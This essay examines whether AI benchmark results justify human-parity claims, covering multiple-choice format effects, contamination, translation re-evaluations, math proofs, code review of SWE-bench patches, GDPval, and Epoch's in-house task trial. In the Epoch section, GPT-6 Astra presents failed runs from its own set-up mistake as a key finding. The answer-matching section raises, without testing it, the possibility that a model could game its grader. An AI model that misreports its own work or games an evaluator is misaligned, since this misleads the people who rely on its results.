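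Average accuracy doesn't show whether a model's errors are concentrated, which matters to someone who wants to use the model. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, points out that small error rates add up when a task has many steps. If each step independently has a 97% chance of going right, a 23-step task succeeds slightly less than half the time. If errors are concentrated, the model will nearly always succeed at a task that avoids its weak spots but may often fail at one that depends on them.

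The 85.8% measures the models' reliability on a selected set of easy questions, not on easy questions in general. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five earlier models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. They also wanted questions with "shock value", where a mistake by a leading model would look absurd. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but it leaves out the questions that the earlier models always got right, and those may well be most easy questions.

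According to Faisal, at least three of four human raters answered each starting question correctly, and the raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt. The best models apparently matched or beat the raters on single attempts, although the two figures may not cover exactly the same prompts. It would be unfair to compare the raters' 90.8% with the models' 85.8%, because only the models had to be right 16 times.

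### Slips and misunderstandings

A low score under the 16-answer rule can have different causes. Suppose two models average 75% on the haiku questions. The first is the model in the table, which is always right on A, B and D and always wrong on C. The second has a 75% chance of being right on each attempt at any question. With four attempts at each question, the first model has no chance of getting credit for the family, and the second has about a 1% chance. But the second model has a 99.6% chance of getting any given question right at least once, including C, which the first model never gets right.

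The first model has a fixed misunderstanding, a potemkin in the formal framework, while the second makes slips. The five leading models on Humanity's First Exam look more like the second. They scored 100% on a companion measure that gives credit for solving a family within four attempts, so they could do the tasks but didn't always succeed.

The types of error support the same conclusion. Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of wrong answers to visual perception. Rojas breaks this down further, finding that 31% of wrong answers involved a misjudged position, direction or path, and 23% involved a miscount. Letting a model reason for longer helped much less on the visual tasks than on text and symbols. A model that names the wrong colour for the third letter on a neon sign probably knows what "third" and "letter" mean and has misread the picture, as people with poor eyesight do.

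So unreliability on this exam is weak evidence that a model lacks understanding, and a perfect score would not be strong evidence that it has it. The four variants in a family share the same logic, so a shortcut that works on one may work on all of them, 16 times out of 16. Repetition rules out luck, and changing the wording and layout rules out shortcuts that depend on those details, but neither checks whether the model can use the idea in a different kind of task. Mancoridis and colleagues checked this by going from definitions to examples and edits. A better test would combine both approaches, with several kinds of task for each concept, repeated attempts, and people taking the same test.

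### Rules that familiar text contradicts

Besides studying failures, researchers look for successes that would be hard to explain without some grasp of meaning. These experiments test a popular description of language models as "stochastic parrots", a phrase that Emily Bender and colleagues introduced in 2021. The strong form of this idea is that models only reproduce surface patterns in their training text, such as which words tend to occur near each other.

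It is difficult to test with ordinary questions whether a model uses meaning or familiar word patterns, because a sentence that makes sense usually also resembles other sentences. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) separated the two explanations by inventing rules for fictional languages. The rules combined features that are rare or unknown in real languages, and the prompts described them in plain English without examples. A model that relied on familiar word patterns would tend to produce the wrong output, while one that used the meaning of the description could get it right. The two explanations therefore predict different results, which they don't on a standard exam.

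The researchers tested GPT-4o, OLMo, a version of Llama that had not been trained to follow instructions, and Qwen with and without step-by-step reasoning, running each 50 times on each rule. They varied the wording of nearly all the prompts so that the results would not depend on one phrasing. There were three kinds of rule. Some tested whether a model treated a word differently when told to use it than when the word merely appeared in the prompt. Others told the model to ignore similarities in meaning that it would normally rely on, and the rest asked it to translate sentences into a very unfamiliar form.

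For every rule, at least one model clearly followed it, and for most rules, most models did. On the translation tasks, some outputs matched the answer key exactly. The tasks were hard, and some models did much better than others. Even so, luck or copying common word sequences would be very unlikely to produce a correct sentence in a language the model had never seen.

Zimmerman and colleagues describe their result as an existence proof and "not evidence of human-equivalent understanding". They also accept that almost anything a model does could count as pattern matching if the patterns can be abstract enough. The study is evidence against the claim that the patterns are all superficial, but someone who thinks models use abstract patterns without understanding can accept every result in it. The paper covers only some of the rules the team has designed, and its models, like those in the potemkin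 experiment, are well behind the best ones of late 2026.

An existence proof also requires much less of a model than Humanity's First Exam does. One clear success in 50 attempts can refute the claim that models never work from meaning. GPT-4o appears in both Zimmerman's study and the potemkin experiment, where it got 38% of the generating tasks wrong on concepts it had defined correctly. These findings are compatible because a model can act on the meaning of an unfamiliar instruction and still fail to apply a familiar concept it has just explained.

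## How much of a multiple-choice score comes from the format?

A multiple-choice exam prints the right answer alongside the wrong ones, so a test-taker only has to recognise it. Someone who doesn't know the answer can guess, and someone who knows a little can often rule out an option or two. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and picks the right option on a share s of the rest. Its score is then

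score = k + (1 − k)s.

If the model guesses among four options, s is 1/4, and a score of 70% means k is 60%. If it can always rule out two wrong options, s is 1/2, and the same score means k is only 40%.

The format adds less to scores near the top of the scale. Even if Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked correctly on half the questions it didn't know, its 97% on the MIR exam would mean that it knew 94% of the answers. If it knew only 70%, it would have to pick correctly on 90% of the rest. Elimination alone is unlikely to achieve that, although a model that had already seen the answers could.

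On a four-option test, examiners can cancel out the gain from blind guessing by deducting a third of a point for each wrong answer. A guesser then gains one point a quarter of the time and loses a third of a point otherwise, which averages zero. But the penalty doesn't remove the benefit of elimination, since a model that can rule out two wrong options still gains a third of a point per guess on average.

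Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, measured how much models benefit from ruling out poor alternatives by pooling the options of several questions. For example, they took five questions about the same passage, put all 20 options in one list and asked models to match each question with its answer. A model that recognises the right answer should still find it, but one that relied on eliminating three poor alternatives now has many more to eliminate. On a reading test called QuALITY, Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 95.5% to 92.3%, while the much weaker Qwen2.5-7B fell from 70.4% to 46.7%.

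The longer list did not by itself lower scores. When the researchers replaced the wrong options with right answers to unrelated questions, every text model did at least as well on QuALITY as on ordinary multiple choice. All the models answered without extended reasoning, which probably lowered their scores in both formats.

### Options without the question

Hiding the question tests the effect of the format more directly. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) showed four open models only the answer options from three benchmarks. In 11 of the 12 model-benchmark combinations, the model did better than it would have by always picking the most common correct letter. The best result was 58.5%, on a benchmark where the task is to choose the most likely continuation of a short text.

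This can work because right and wrong options tend to differ. Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim (2026), in *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options*, found that always picking the option most prevalent in Wikipedia scored up to 9 percentage points above chance on science exams. Other cues come from careless writing. In *The impact of item-writing flaws and item complexity on examination item difficulty*, 22.9% of 1,682 multiple-choice questions from university exams had implausible wrong options, and 15.4% had grammatical clues.

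Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model to pick answers using any cues in the options, without seeing the questions. They then tested it the same way on new items. On MMLU, a popular benchmark covering 57 subjects, it scored 39%, where chance is 25%. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version with ten options per question, many of them written by GPT-4 Turbo, it scored 41%, where chance is 10%. Adding wrong options had made random guessing less successful but left plenty of cues for a trained model. These scores show that the options contain usable cues, but not that other models use them when they can see the question.

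Stronger models can also work out what the question must have been. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 models only the answer options, and GPT-5 got 55.7% right on a set of school science questions. The researchers then read the written reasoning of three other models. Some of it was shallow. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly picked a car engine over a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle because only the engine isn't found in a kitchen. This shortcut failed when the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove. But models often tried to guess the missing question, and when they then chose the correct answer, their guess matched the original question 83% of the time. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model really reached its answer, so this evidence is only suggestive.

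The largest recent test uses 11,990 questions from Ukraine's exam for appellate judges. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) showed Claude Haiku 4.5 only the answer options, eight times in different orders, and removed every question it got right at least five times. On the remaining 8,128 questions, Haiku scored 20.4% from the options alone, below the 25% expected by chance. GPT-5.6 scored 51.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 49.3%, also from the options alone. Removing the questions that one model can guess therefore doesn't stop a better model from scoring well above chance on the rest.

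Most of the 18 other models scored close to chance after Ovcharov adjusted for their preference for certain answer letters. Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, scored 29.2%, but it answered A 92% of the time, and A was right 29% of the time. GPT-5.6 had almost no such preference. Memorized questions don't seem to explain the high scores either. Ovcharov hid a wrong option and asked models to reproduce it, which they could hardly do from legal knowledge. Gemini 3.1 Pro did this almost word for word in 8.6% of cases, but it was no better at answering those questions blind.

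GPT-5.6's blind scores may reflect its knowledge of the law. One question asks what a child under 14 may do independently, and two of the options are "perform minor everyday transactions" and "perform various everyday transactions". Anyone who knows the civil code can recognize the first as the right wording without reading the question. A model that answers this way knows some law but hasn't shown that it can apply it to a problem. When the options were phrases such as "i and iii", which refer to statements in the hidden question, blind scores fell to chance.

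GPT-5.6 scored 95.8% on a sample of the filtered set when it could see the questions. If it picked the correct option on 51.5% of the questions it didn't know, the formula gives a k of 91%. The options can help a model a lot on questions it doesn't know, but there are few such questions when the score is this high.

### Questions without the options

Recognising an answer is often easier than producing one. A test-taker asked to pick the product of 17 and 23 from 391, 394, 397 and 398 only has to notice that 7 × 3 ends in 1. Without the options, they have to do the multiplication.

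Chandak and colleagues therefore removed the options and had models answer in their own words. A second model compared each response with the reference answer, a method they call answer matching. They tested the method on hard maths problems whose answers a program could check. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement with the program was 0.97 for answer matching and 0.26 for multiple choice. In most of the multiple-choice disagreements, the model picked the right option but could not produce the right answer without the options. On science and general-knowledge questions, the best models for answer matching agreed with human graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other.

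Accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell by more than 20% across models. Rankings also changed, with GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku moving up and some open models that had done well on multiple choice dropping sharply. The researchers had not tested whether a model could fool the matcher by giving several answers or a vague one.

Removing the options can also make a question unfair. For example, "Which of these is a risk factor?" has many correct answers without the options. Chandak and colleagues had to discard more than half of their questions for reasons like this, and the rest were skewed towards science and mathematics.

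*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports a similar comparison on newer models. Removing the options lowered average accuracy on GPQA-Diamond from 66% to 51%, and the best score from 91% to 77%. These figures give a rough estimate of s, assuming that models still got the questions they could answer without the options right when they saw them. On average, models picked correctly on 15 of the 49 questions in every 100 that they couldn't answer without the options, or 31%, which is only a little better than guessing. For the best scores, the equivalent figure is 14 out of 23, or 61%, so the options do much more for the best models than allow a lucky guess. They may help a model eliminate wrong answers, or just indicate what kind of answer the examiner wants.

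### When the right answer is missing

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) changed the format another way, by replacing the correct option in medical exam questions with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was the right choice for 68 questions, and six models answered both versions of each.

| Model | Original questions | Right option replaced |
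| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2% | 61.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6% | 58.8% |
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 48.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% |

The two versions of a question set different tasks, which weakens Bedi and colleagues' argument that a model that reasons through a case should do equally well on both because the medicine hasn't changed. The original question asks which of four options is best, and a doctor can answer it without deciding whether the second-best option would be acceptable. To choose "none of the other answers", the doctor has to reject all three of the others. *None of the Others (2025)*, which proposed this kind of test, points out that the phrase is common in exams but usually isn't the right answer. A model that has learned this will be less likely to choose it.

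No doctors took the modified exam, so nobody knows how far their scores would have dropped. In *Wait, that's not an option (2024)*, human participants given questions of this kind noticed on average only two out of three that had no correct option. The models did worse, which suggests that the oddness of the questions explains only some of their errors.

Eltahir and colleagues found that the wording also matters for newer models. They removed some of the right answers from their pooled lists and told models that they could answer "none". Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite still gave an answer to 69.8% of the questions that no longer had a right one. On ordinary multiple-choice versions with "none of these" printed among the options, it chose a wrong answer only 24.2% of the time. The model could evidently reject many wrong answers, but it did so much less often when "none" appeared only in the instructions.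 Gemini 3.8 Flash did much better on the pooled lists, wrongly answering 16.7% of these questions.

### Questions that were in the training data

A model may also have been trained on the test's questions. This can happen with any published test, but it especially helps on multiple choice, because the model needs to remember only enough of the answer to recognise it. *Infini-gram mini (2025)* found 27.7% of MMLU's questions in a large collection of web text used for training.

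Finding a question in the training data doesn't show how much that exposure raised the score. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), researchers deliberately trained a small model on six benchmarks, three times each. It scored 10.8 percentage points higher on average than the same model trained on a similar amount of other material. Most of those benchmarks were maths problems without answer options, and accidental exposure is usually less concentrated.

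Accidental leaks of test questions into training data can be hard to notice. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English (2026)* reports that the developers' software took in GPQA's test questions because the file was labelled "train". The developers tracked benchmark scores throughout training and saw no sudden jump. The training data contained reworded versions of the questions, mixed with a great deal of other text, so the score rose slowly and looked like real progress.

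New questions are the simplest safeguard. GPT-4o scored 88.0% on MMLU but 73.4% on *MMLU-CF (2024)*, a similar test with secret questions. Some of that gap may be because the new questions were harder. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 before the January 2026 MIR exam, so the model can't have learned the answers to that paper in training, although it may have seen similar questions from earlier years.

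### People use the options too

Students also exploit the multiple-choice format. In *Answering Reading Comprehension Items without Passages on the SAT*, undergraduates scored well above chance on reading questions without seeing the passages. Those who did better also tended to have higher verbal SAT scores, so this skill was related to the abilities the exam was meant to measure.

Medical students seem to score lower when they have no options to choose from. Sher, Arshad and colleagues (2026), in *Very short answer questions vs. multiple choice questions in health professions education*, combined results from six groups of students. In five of them, scores were 0.86 standard deviations lower on questions that required an answer of a few words than on multiple-choice questions. The sixth group scored higher on the short-answer questions, and when it was included, the overall difference was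 not statistically significant.

A claim of human parity can therefore hold even when the format inflates scores a lot, provided that it helps people and the model equally. If it doesn't, they can get the same score while knowing different amounts. Suppose both score 80%. If the people guess among all four options when they don't know the answer, they know about 73% of the answers. If the model can always rule out two options and guesses between the other two, it knows only 60%. To check for this, evaluators would have to give the same questions to people and models both with and without the options.

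### Claims that a multiple-choice score can carry

Multiple choice is often good enough for ranking models. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries (2026)*, chatbots answered questions about the news with and without options. GPT-5's accuracy was about 15% lower without them, but the order of the models stayed the same. On *ORQA (2026)*, a test of occupational knowledge, the leading models scored 78–80% with options and 71–73% without, again in the same order. Eltahir and colleagues' pooled text tests also gave rankings close to the originals, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.97. The changes Chandak and colleagues found are still a reason not to rely on small differences, particularly between models from different kinds of developer.

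Cost is a weaker argument for multiple choice than it used to be. Chandak and colleagues found that answer matching cost no more, because models wrote longer responses when they had options to consider. Multiple choice still has the advantage that grading is exact and doesn't depend on a grader that could be fooled.

A high score on new questions is also good evidence that a model can choose correctly from a list that contains the right answer. Some real tasks are like this, such as assigning a standard code to a medical record. In a subject like medicine, a high score is also evidence of considerable knowledge, since no known shortcut would get a model without that knowledge to 97% on an unseen exam. The score doesn't establish how often the model would give the right answer without seeing the options, or whether it would object if every option were wrong. Testing those abilities requires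 free-response questions and questions with no correct option. In *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025) recommend keeping multiple choice for some purposes but having models write and explain their answers more often, which would give graders more to judge.

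## Does parity last when more of the work is judged?

In March 2018, Microsoft announced that its software translated Chinese news into English as well as professional translators did. Within months, two other groups had people judge the translations again under stricter conditions, and these judges rated the professionals' work higher. In mathematics, leading models in early 2025 could produce the right final answers to hard contest problems but usually not the proofs. By July, however, they were writing proofs at gold-medal standard. Results in software and office work fall somewhere between these two cases.

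### One sentence at a time

Microsoft's *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018) defines parity as no statistically significant difference between people's quality scores for a system's translations and their scores for human translations. Bilingual crowd workers saw one Chinese sentence and one English translation at a time, and rated on a slider from 0 to 100 how accurately the English conveyed the meaning. The researchers added deliberately damaged translations and excluded workers who failed to notice them. The human translations came from a commercial vendor, whose translators had instructions to work from scratch without online translation tools.

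Microsoft's top-scoring system averaged 69.0 and the vendor's translators 68.5, with at least 1,827 ratings each. A definition based on "no significant difference" rewards small studies, but this one was large. In standardised units the system was 0.017 standard deviations ahead. If the ratings were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.05 behind to 0.08 ahead, which is a narrow range. (They weren't quite independent, because nearly the same workers rated the same sentences in three rounds.)

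The ratings could also detect differences between translations. The public translation services of Microsoft and Google scored only 56.0 and 54.1. The test's original English translations, also done by humans, scored 62.1, significantly below Microsoft's new system. So the system tied with one set of human translations and beat another, much as Microsoft's speech recogniser had matched one company's transcribers and trailed another's.

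The crowd workers rated the two sets of sentences about equally, and the same test with more statistical power would probably have produced the same result.

### Whole articles

In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) changed how people judged translations by the same system and the same vendor. They hired professional translators with at least three years' experience, showed them both translations side by side and asked which was better, allowing ties. Four translators also saw the Chinese and judged which version better expressed its meaning, while four others saw only the English and judged which was better English. Each translator judged single sentences in random order and whole articles, which averaged about eight sentences.

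| What the raters saw | Preferred the human translation | Preferred the machine translation | Human share, ignoring ties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese and English, single sentences | 86 | 103 | 46% |
| Chinese and English, whole articles | 104 | 74 | 58% |
| English only, single sentences | 106 | 66 | 62% |
| English only, whole articles | 99 | 44 | 69% |

Professionals who could see the Chinese original had no significant preference between human and machine translations of single sentences, but they significantly preferred the human translations of whole articles. Expertise alone therefore wasn't enough to produce a clear preference. A significant result and a nonsignificant one can be almost the same, so the two need to be compared directly. The share of preferences that went to the human translation was 13 percentage points higher for articles than for sentences. If the judgements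 were independent, a change that large in either direction would happen by chance only about one time in 75. The evidence is somewhat weaker than that because the raters all judged the same 50 articles and often disagreed with one another, and only half of the raters contributed usable results for single sentences.

Läubli and colleagues read the articles where the extra context had made the most difference and found the kind of mistake they had expected. In one six-sentence article about a new app, the human translator called the app "WeChat Move the Car" throughout, while the machine translation used "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". A rater who sees only a sentence about "WeChat Move" has little reason to object, but someone reading the whole article might think it was about three apps.

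Pronouns can cause the same problem. Chinese often leaves out the subject of a sentence when it is clear from context, but English usually needs one. Suppose an article introduces a woman who runs a factory, and a later sentence mentions a plan to retire without naming a subject. A rater would need to have read the beginning of the article to see that "He plans to retire" is a mistranslation.

Showing sentences in random order removes the relations between them, and removing part of an output can only make two sources harder to tell apart. Here it removed the part of the job that the system didn't do. Like other leading systems at the time, the system translated each sentence without using the rest of the article, while human translators could use all of it. Because the test also treated sentences separately, it could hardly reveal the system's main weakness.

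Raters who saw only the English preferred the human version more strongly than raters who also saw the Chinese, even for single sentences, which surprised Läubli and colleagues. Seeing the Chinese text may make real judges less accurate, though it couldn't do so for an ideal judge. One explanation the researchers consider is that most of the raters who saw both languages were native Chinese speakers, who may have been more forgiving of English that followed the Chinese closely.

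The choice of texts mattered too. About half the Chinese sentences in Microsoft's test were translations of articles first written in English, so the software was partly turning English news back into English. Translated text tends to be simpler than original writing and to keep some of the source language's structure, which makes it easier to translate back. Toral and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, found evidence against parity when they considered only text originally written in Chinese. They also found that professional translators agreed with each other more than non-experts did and were better at telling human translations from machine ones. Läubli and colleagues had used only articles originally in Chinese, so the origin of the text can't explain the tie they found on single sentences.

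A later analysis, *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020), also counted errors and found significantly fewer in the professional translations. It recommends using professional translators as judges, showing them whole documents, testing fluency as well as accuracy, and starting from original texts.

Some parity claims held up better under these conditions. *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020) re-examined claims from the field's main annual competition in 2019, covering three translation directions, and rejected all of them except parity from English into German. But in *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), professional translators with access to the full documents marked individual errors in the output of the best systems from the 2020 competition. They clearly preferred human translations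 in both language pairs tested, including English to German. Crowd workers had ranked the same systems quite differently.

So the gap had not reliably closed by 2020, two years after the first claim of parity. These results all come from systems older than today's language models, which can read an entire article before translating any of it and so don't have the limitation that produced three names for one app. The 2018 experiments are good evidence that judging sentence by sentence can hide a difference, but they provide almost no evidence about whether a professional would still beat the best models of 2026.

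### Right answers without proofs

Mathematics contests differ in how much of a student's work graders see. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) has 15 questions, each with a whole number from 0 to 999 as its answer, and graders look only at that number. The USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), for which students qualify partly through the AIME, sets six problems and asks for a complete proof of each, worth up to seven points.

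A solver can reach the right number with reasoning that would earn no credit as a proof. Suppose every pair of points on a circle is joined by a straight line, and no three lines cross at the same spot inside. With one, two, three and four points, the lines divide the circle into 1, 2, 4 and 8 regions. Someone who guesses that the number keeps doubling will correctly answer 16 for five points, but will answer 32 for six, when the true number is 31. Grading only the final number can't distinguish this guess from a derivation unless the problem happens to use six points. A person grading proofs would reject the reasoning in both cases.

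By early 2025, the best models did about as well on the AIME as top human contestants. *Proof or Bluff?* (2025) tested whether models could also write proofs. Experts graded full solutions by 11 leading models to the 2025 USAMO problems. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, earned about a quarter of the available points, and most of the others earned less than 5%.

Olympiad problems are harder than AIME problems, so this comparison changed the difficulty as well as how much of the work was judged. Students who qualify for the olympiad also find it much harder, so the models' scores would have fallen somewhat even if their proofs had been as good as their answers. Graders could have isolated the effect of judging the proof by marking the models' full solutions to AIME problems that the models had answered correctly. Still, scores below 5% were far lower than someone would have predicted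 from the AIME results alone.

The gap then closed quickly. In July 2025, about four months after that olympiad, Google DeepMind announced that an advanced version of Gemini had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the most prestigious contest for school students. Working in ordinary language, it solved five of the six problems and earned 35 of 42 points from the contest's coordinators, who graded its answers. OpenAI announced the same score for an experimental model. Both results came sooner than many forecasters had expected.

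The earlier failure seems to have been partly due to how researchers used the models. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) cites an experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the same model that had earned a quarter of the points on the American olympiad. The researchers had it repeatedly check its own proofs for mistakes and revise them, and it solved five of the six international problems. The two results aren't directly comparable because the problems were different, but they suggest that the model could already write good proofs some of the time and recognise many of its bad ones, and that a single attempt understated its ability.

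The 2026 results go well beyond school contests. Many of them use Lean, a language for writing proofs in enough detail that a computer can check every step. Linford (2026), in *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust*, reports that in November Anthropic's AI built a machine-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Mathematicians had already proved the theorem in the 1990s, so the achievement was writing out an enormous argument without a gap.

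Scores on tests that collect only answers moved in the same direction. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems whose answers a program can check. It also says the model had already helped solve long-standing open problems.

In mathematics, the narrow result was an early sign of the wider ability. The AIME checks only final answers, but within months models learned to write the arguments too, at olympiad level. The limit reported in *Proof or Bluff?* was therefore temporary. Still, the AIME scores in March 2025 did not show that models could already write olympiad proofs, at least as people then used them.

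Two features of mathematics probably helped. Finding the right answer to a hard problem usually requires many of the ideas that a proof needs. Developers can also tell a model during training whether a formal proof has succeeded, because a computer can check the proof exactly, which no program can do for the tone of a translated article.

### Code that passes the tests

Software also has automatic checkers, but they cover only some of what a programmer wants. SWE-bench Verified, one of the best-known coding benchmarks, consists of 500 problems that people reported in open-source projects. A model gets the report and the code and writes a patch, a set of changes to fix the problem. Automated tests then check whether the patch works. On a real project, maintainers decide whether to accept, or "merge", a patch, and they also care whether they will be able to read and maintain the new code.

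In a comparison published in March 2026, four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 patches by five models, without knowing who or what had written them. The models ranged from an early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 265 of their patches had passed the automated tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches that people had written and the projects had merged.

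The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, although all of them had been accepted before. A model whose patches were as good as people's would therefore also score about 68%, not 100%, so the researchers divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. When patches that failed the tests were counted as rejected, the models' adjusted scores averaged 24 percentage points lower when maintainers decided than when the tests did. Without the adjustment, the difference was 35 points.

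The human baseline makes the comparison fairer, but it is imprecise because it comes from only 47 patches. The 68% baseline has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 54% to 80%. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score is 50%, but it could be anywhere from 43% to 63% depending on the true baseline. The published intervals don't include this uncertainty.

Some of the rejected patches didn't properly fix the problem or broke something else, and the tests had missed it. Others worked but were needlessly long or ignored the project's conventions. Avoiding these faults is part of the job because other people will have to change the code later, though the faults may seem trivial to anyone who only runs the software.

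Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI notes in a discussion of flawed coding benchmarks that programmers often write tests to confirm one particular fix, and these may reject a different fix that works just as well. This seems to have been rare on SWE-bench Verified. When the maintainers reviewed failed patches for 27 problems, they found an acceptable patch for only one of the problems.

The models were at a disadvantage because each submitted a patch once and never saw the maintainers' comments, while a human programmer would normally revise the code and resubmit it. Better instructions might also have prevented some of the complaints about style. The result is therefore better evidence about unrevised patches than about what the models could have achieved with a reviewer's help.

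The gap showed no sign of closing among these models, which were released between mid-2024 and September 2025. Test scores rose about 10 percentage points a year faster than scores from maintainers, but the standard error was 5.5 points, and the difference largely disappeared when the researchers looked only at models that were the best available when they were released. In an earlier comparison on 18 much larger tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 38% but produced nothing that was ready to merge. Models of late 2026 program far better than these, and repeating the experiment with them could give quite different results.

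### Reports, charts and freelance projects

Office work rarely comes with automated tests, so evaluators have to ask people whether the finished work is good. OpenAI's GDPval, introduced in September 2025, does this for tasks such as drafting a legal brief or preparing a spreadsheet for a client, drawn from 44 occupations. Experienced professionals wrote the tasks and completed them themselves. Other experts from the same occupation then compared each professional's work with a model's, without knowing which was which.

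At the launch, the experts rated work by the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the professional's in just under 48% of comparisons. By December 2025, OpenAI was reporting about 71% for GPT-5.2. These figures count ties as successes, so a model that equals the professionals would score above 50%. If experts call a tie in 20% of comparisons and split the rest evenly, for example, the model scores 60%. With the same share of ties, a score of 71% would mean that the model won about 51% of comparisons and lost 29%.

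GDPval's judges see a finished document rather than just a letter or a number, but the test still leaves out a large part of most jobs. The model receives a clear brief and the files it needs. It doesn't have to find out what the client really wants, notice that a file is missing or respond to comments.

Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) make a different objection in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, which is that GDPval chose its fields by their share of the economy. Their benchmark leaves out industries such as government and real estate and concentrates on fields such as chip design and finance, where they expect the best models to matter most. That is a reasonable way to follow progress at the frontier, but GDPval's choice is better for supporting a claim about how much ordinary office work a model can do.

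The Remote Labor Index is a benchmark made up of complete freelance projects, including architecture, video and 3D design. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with what a paid professional delivered and decide whether a client would accept it as at least as good. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best AI agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects when the benchmark came out. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, nearly double the 8.3% of Claude Opus 4.8. Some of the increase since the launch may come from the supporting software, which the benchmark's developers improved over the same period.

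Only part of the difference between 71% and 16% can be due to how much of the work people judged, because the two benchmarks also cover different kinds of work. Many freelance projects need video, audio or 3D files, which models have had more trouble with than text. But a lower score on complete projects is what one would expect if they contain more ways to fail than well-specified documents do.

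### A research group tests its own jobs

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, ran the most demanding version of this kind of test, using tasks from its own work. In October 2026 it gave six leading models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and roughly the information a new employee would get (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). It had one attempt at each task and no help from people. Staff then graded the results by the standards they would apply to a colleague.

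*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. A model could get this score without finishing any of the tasks, for example by meeting 13 of 20 requirements on each. In fact, Epoch would have rejected or sent back every submission. The requirements that models met may also have been the easier ones.

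A polished document can be misleading. In one case, GPT-6 Astra had to run a small pilot experiment on other AI models. It set the limit on response length too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A judge who read only the write-up might have found this interesting, but anyone who checked how the experiment worked would have seen that the finding came from a mistake in the set-up.

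Claude Fable 5.1 had trouble with design. Epoch gave it many examples of the group's style and asked for a graphic, but it crowded so much information into the chart that the point was hard to see. An Epoch designer given the same task made a simple, clear one. In general, models did well on clearly defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, and worse on tasks that required judgement.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the exercise in November with newer models, and again none of the six met the standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 17 percentage points higher. The two were roughly tied on Epoch's index, which combines results from many benchmarks, so hand-grading revealed a large difference that narrower tests did not show. In the research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas,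 settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

Anthropic's best score rose from 65% to 82% in about a month. If the tasks and grading stayed the same, the remaining gap could close soon, although the last few requirements may be the hardest. Models can already do some parts of the work. In the November test, two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor did, though they fell short of the standard for employees. Before the October results came out, Epoch had also dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing tasks that models can do makes the average score lower than it would be for the whole job.

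The 100% mark is the standard Epoch expects of its staff, but people don't always meet such standards on their first attempt. The software maintainers rejected about a third of the human patches that their own projects had merged. A new Epoch employee with one try, no feedback and no colleague to ask might also fall short of 100%. That person's score would be the fairest comparison for the models' 65% and 82%.

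## Do the same answers mean the same reasoning?

A model can do as well as people while using a completely different method. A client who only wants the finished report may not mind, but the method matters to psychologists who hope to learn about the human mind from a model. It also matters to anyone trying to predict where a model will fail, because two methods that agree on one set of questions can disagree on another. Colby's team faced the same issue with PARRY, which they intended to simulate paranoid thinking, not only paranoid conversation.

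### What shared mistakes show

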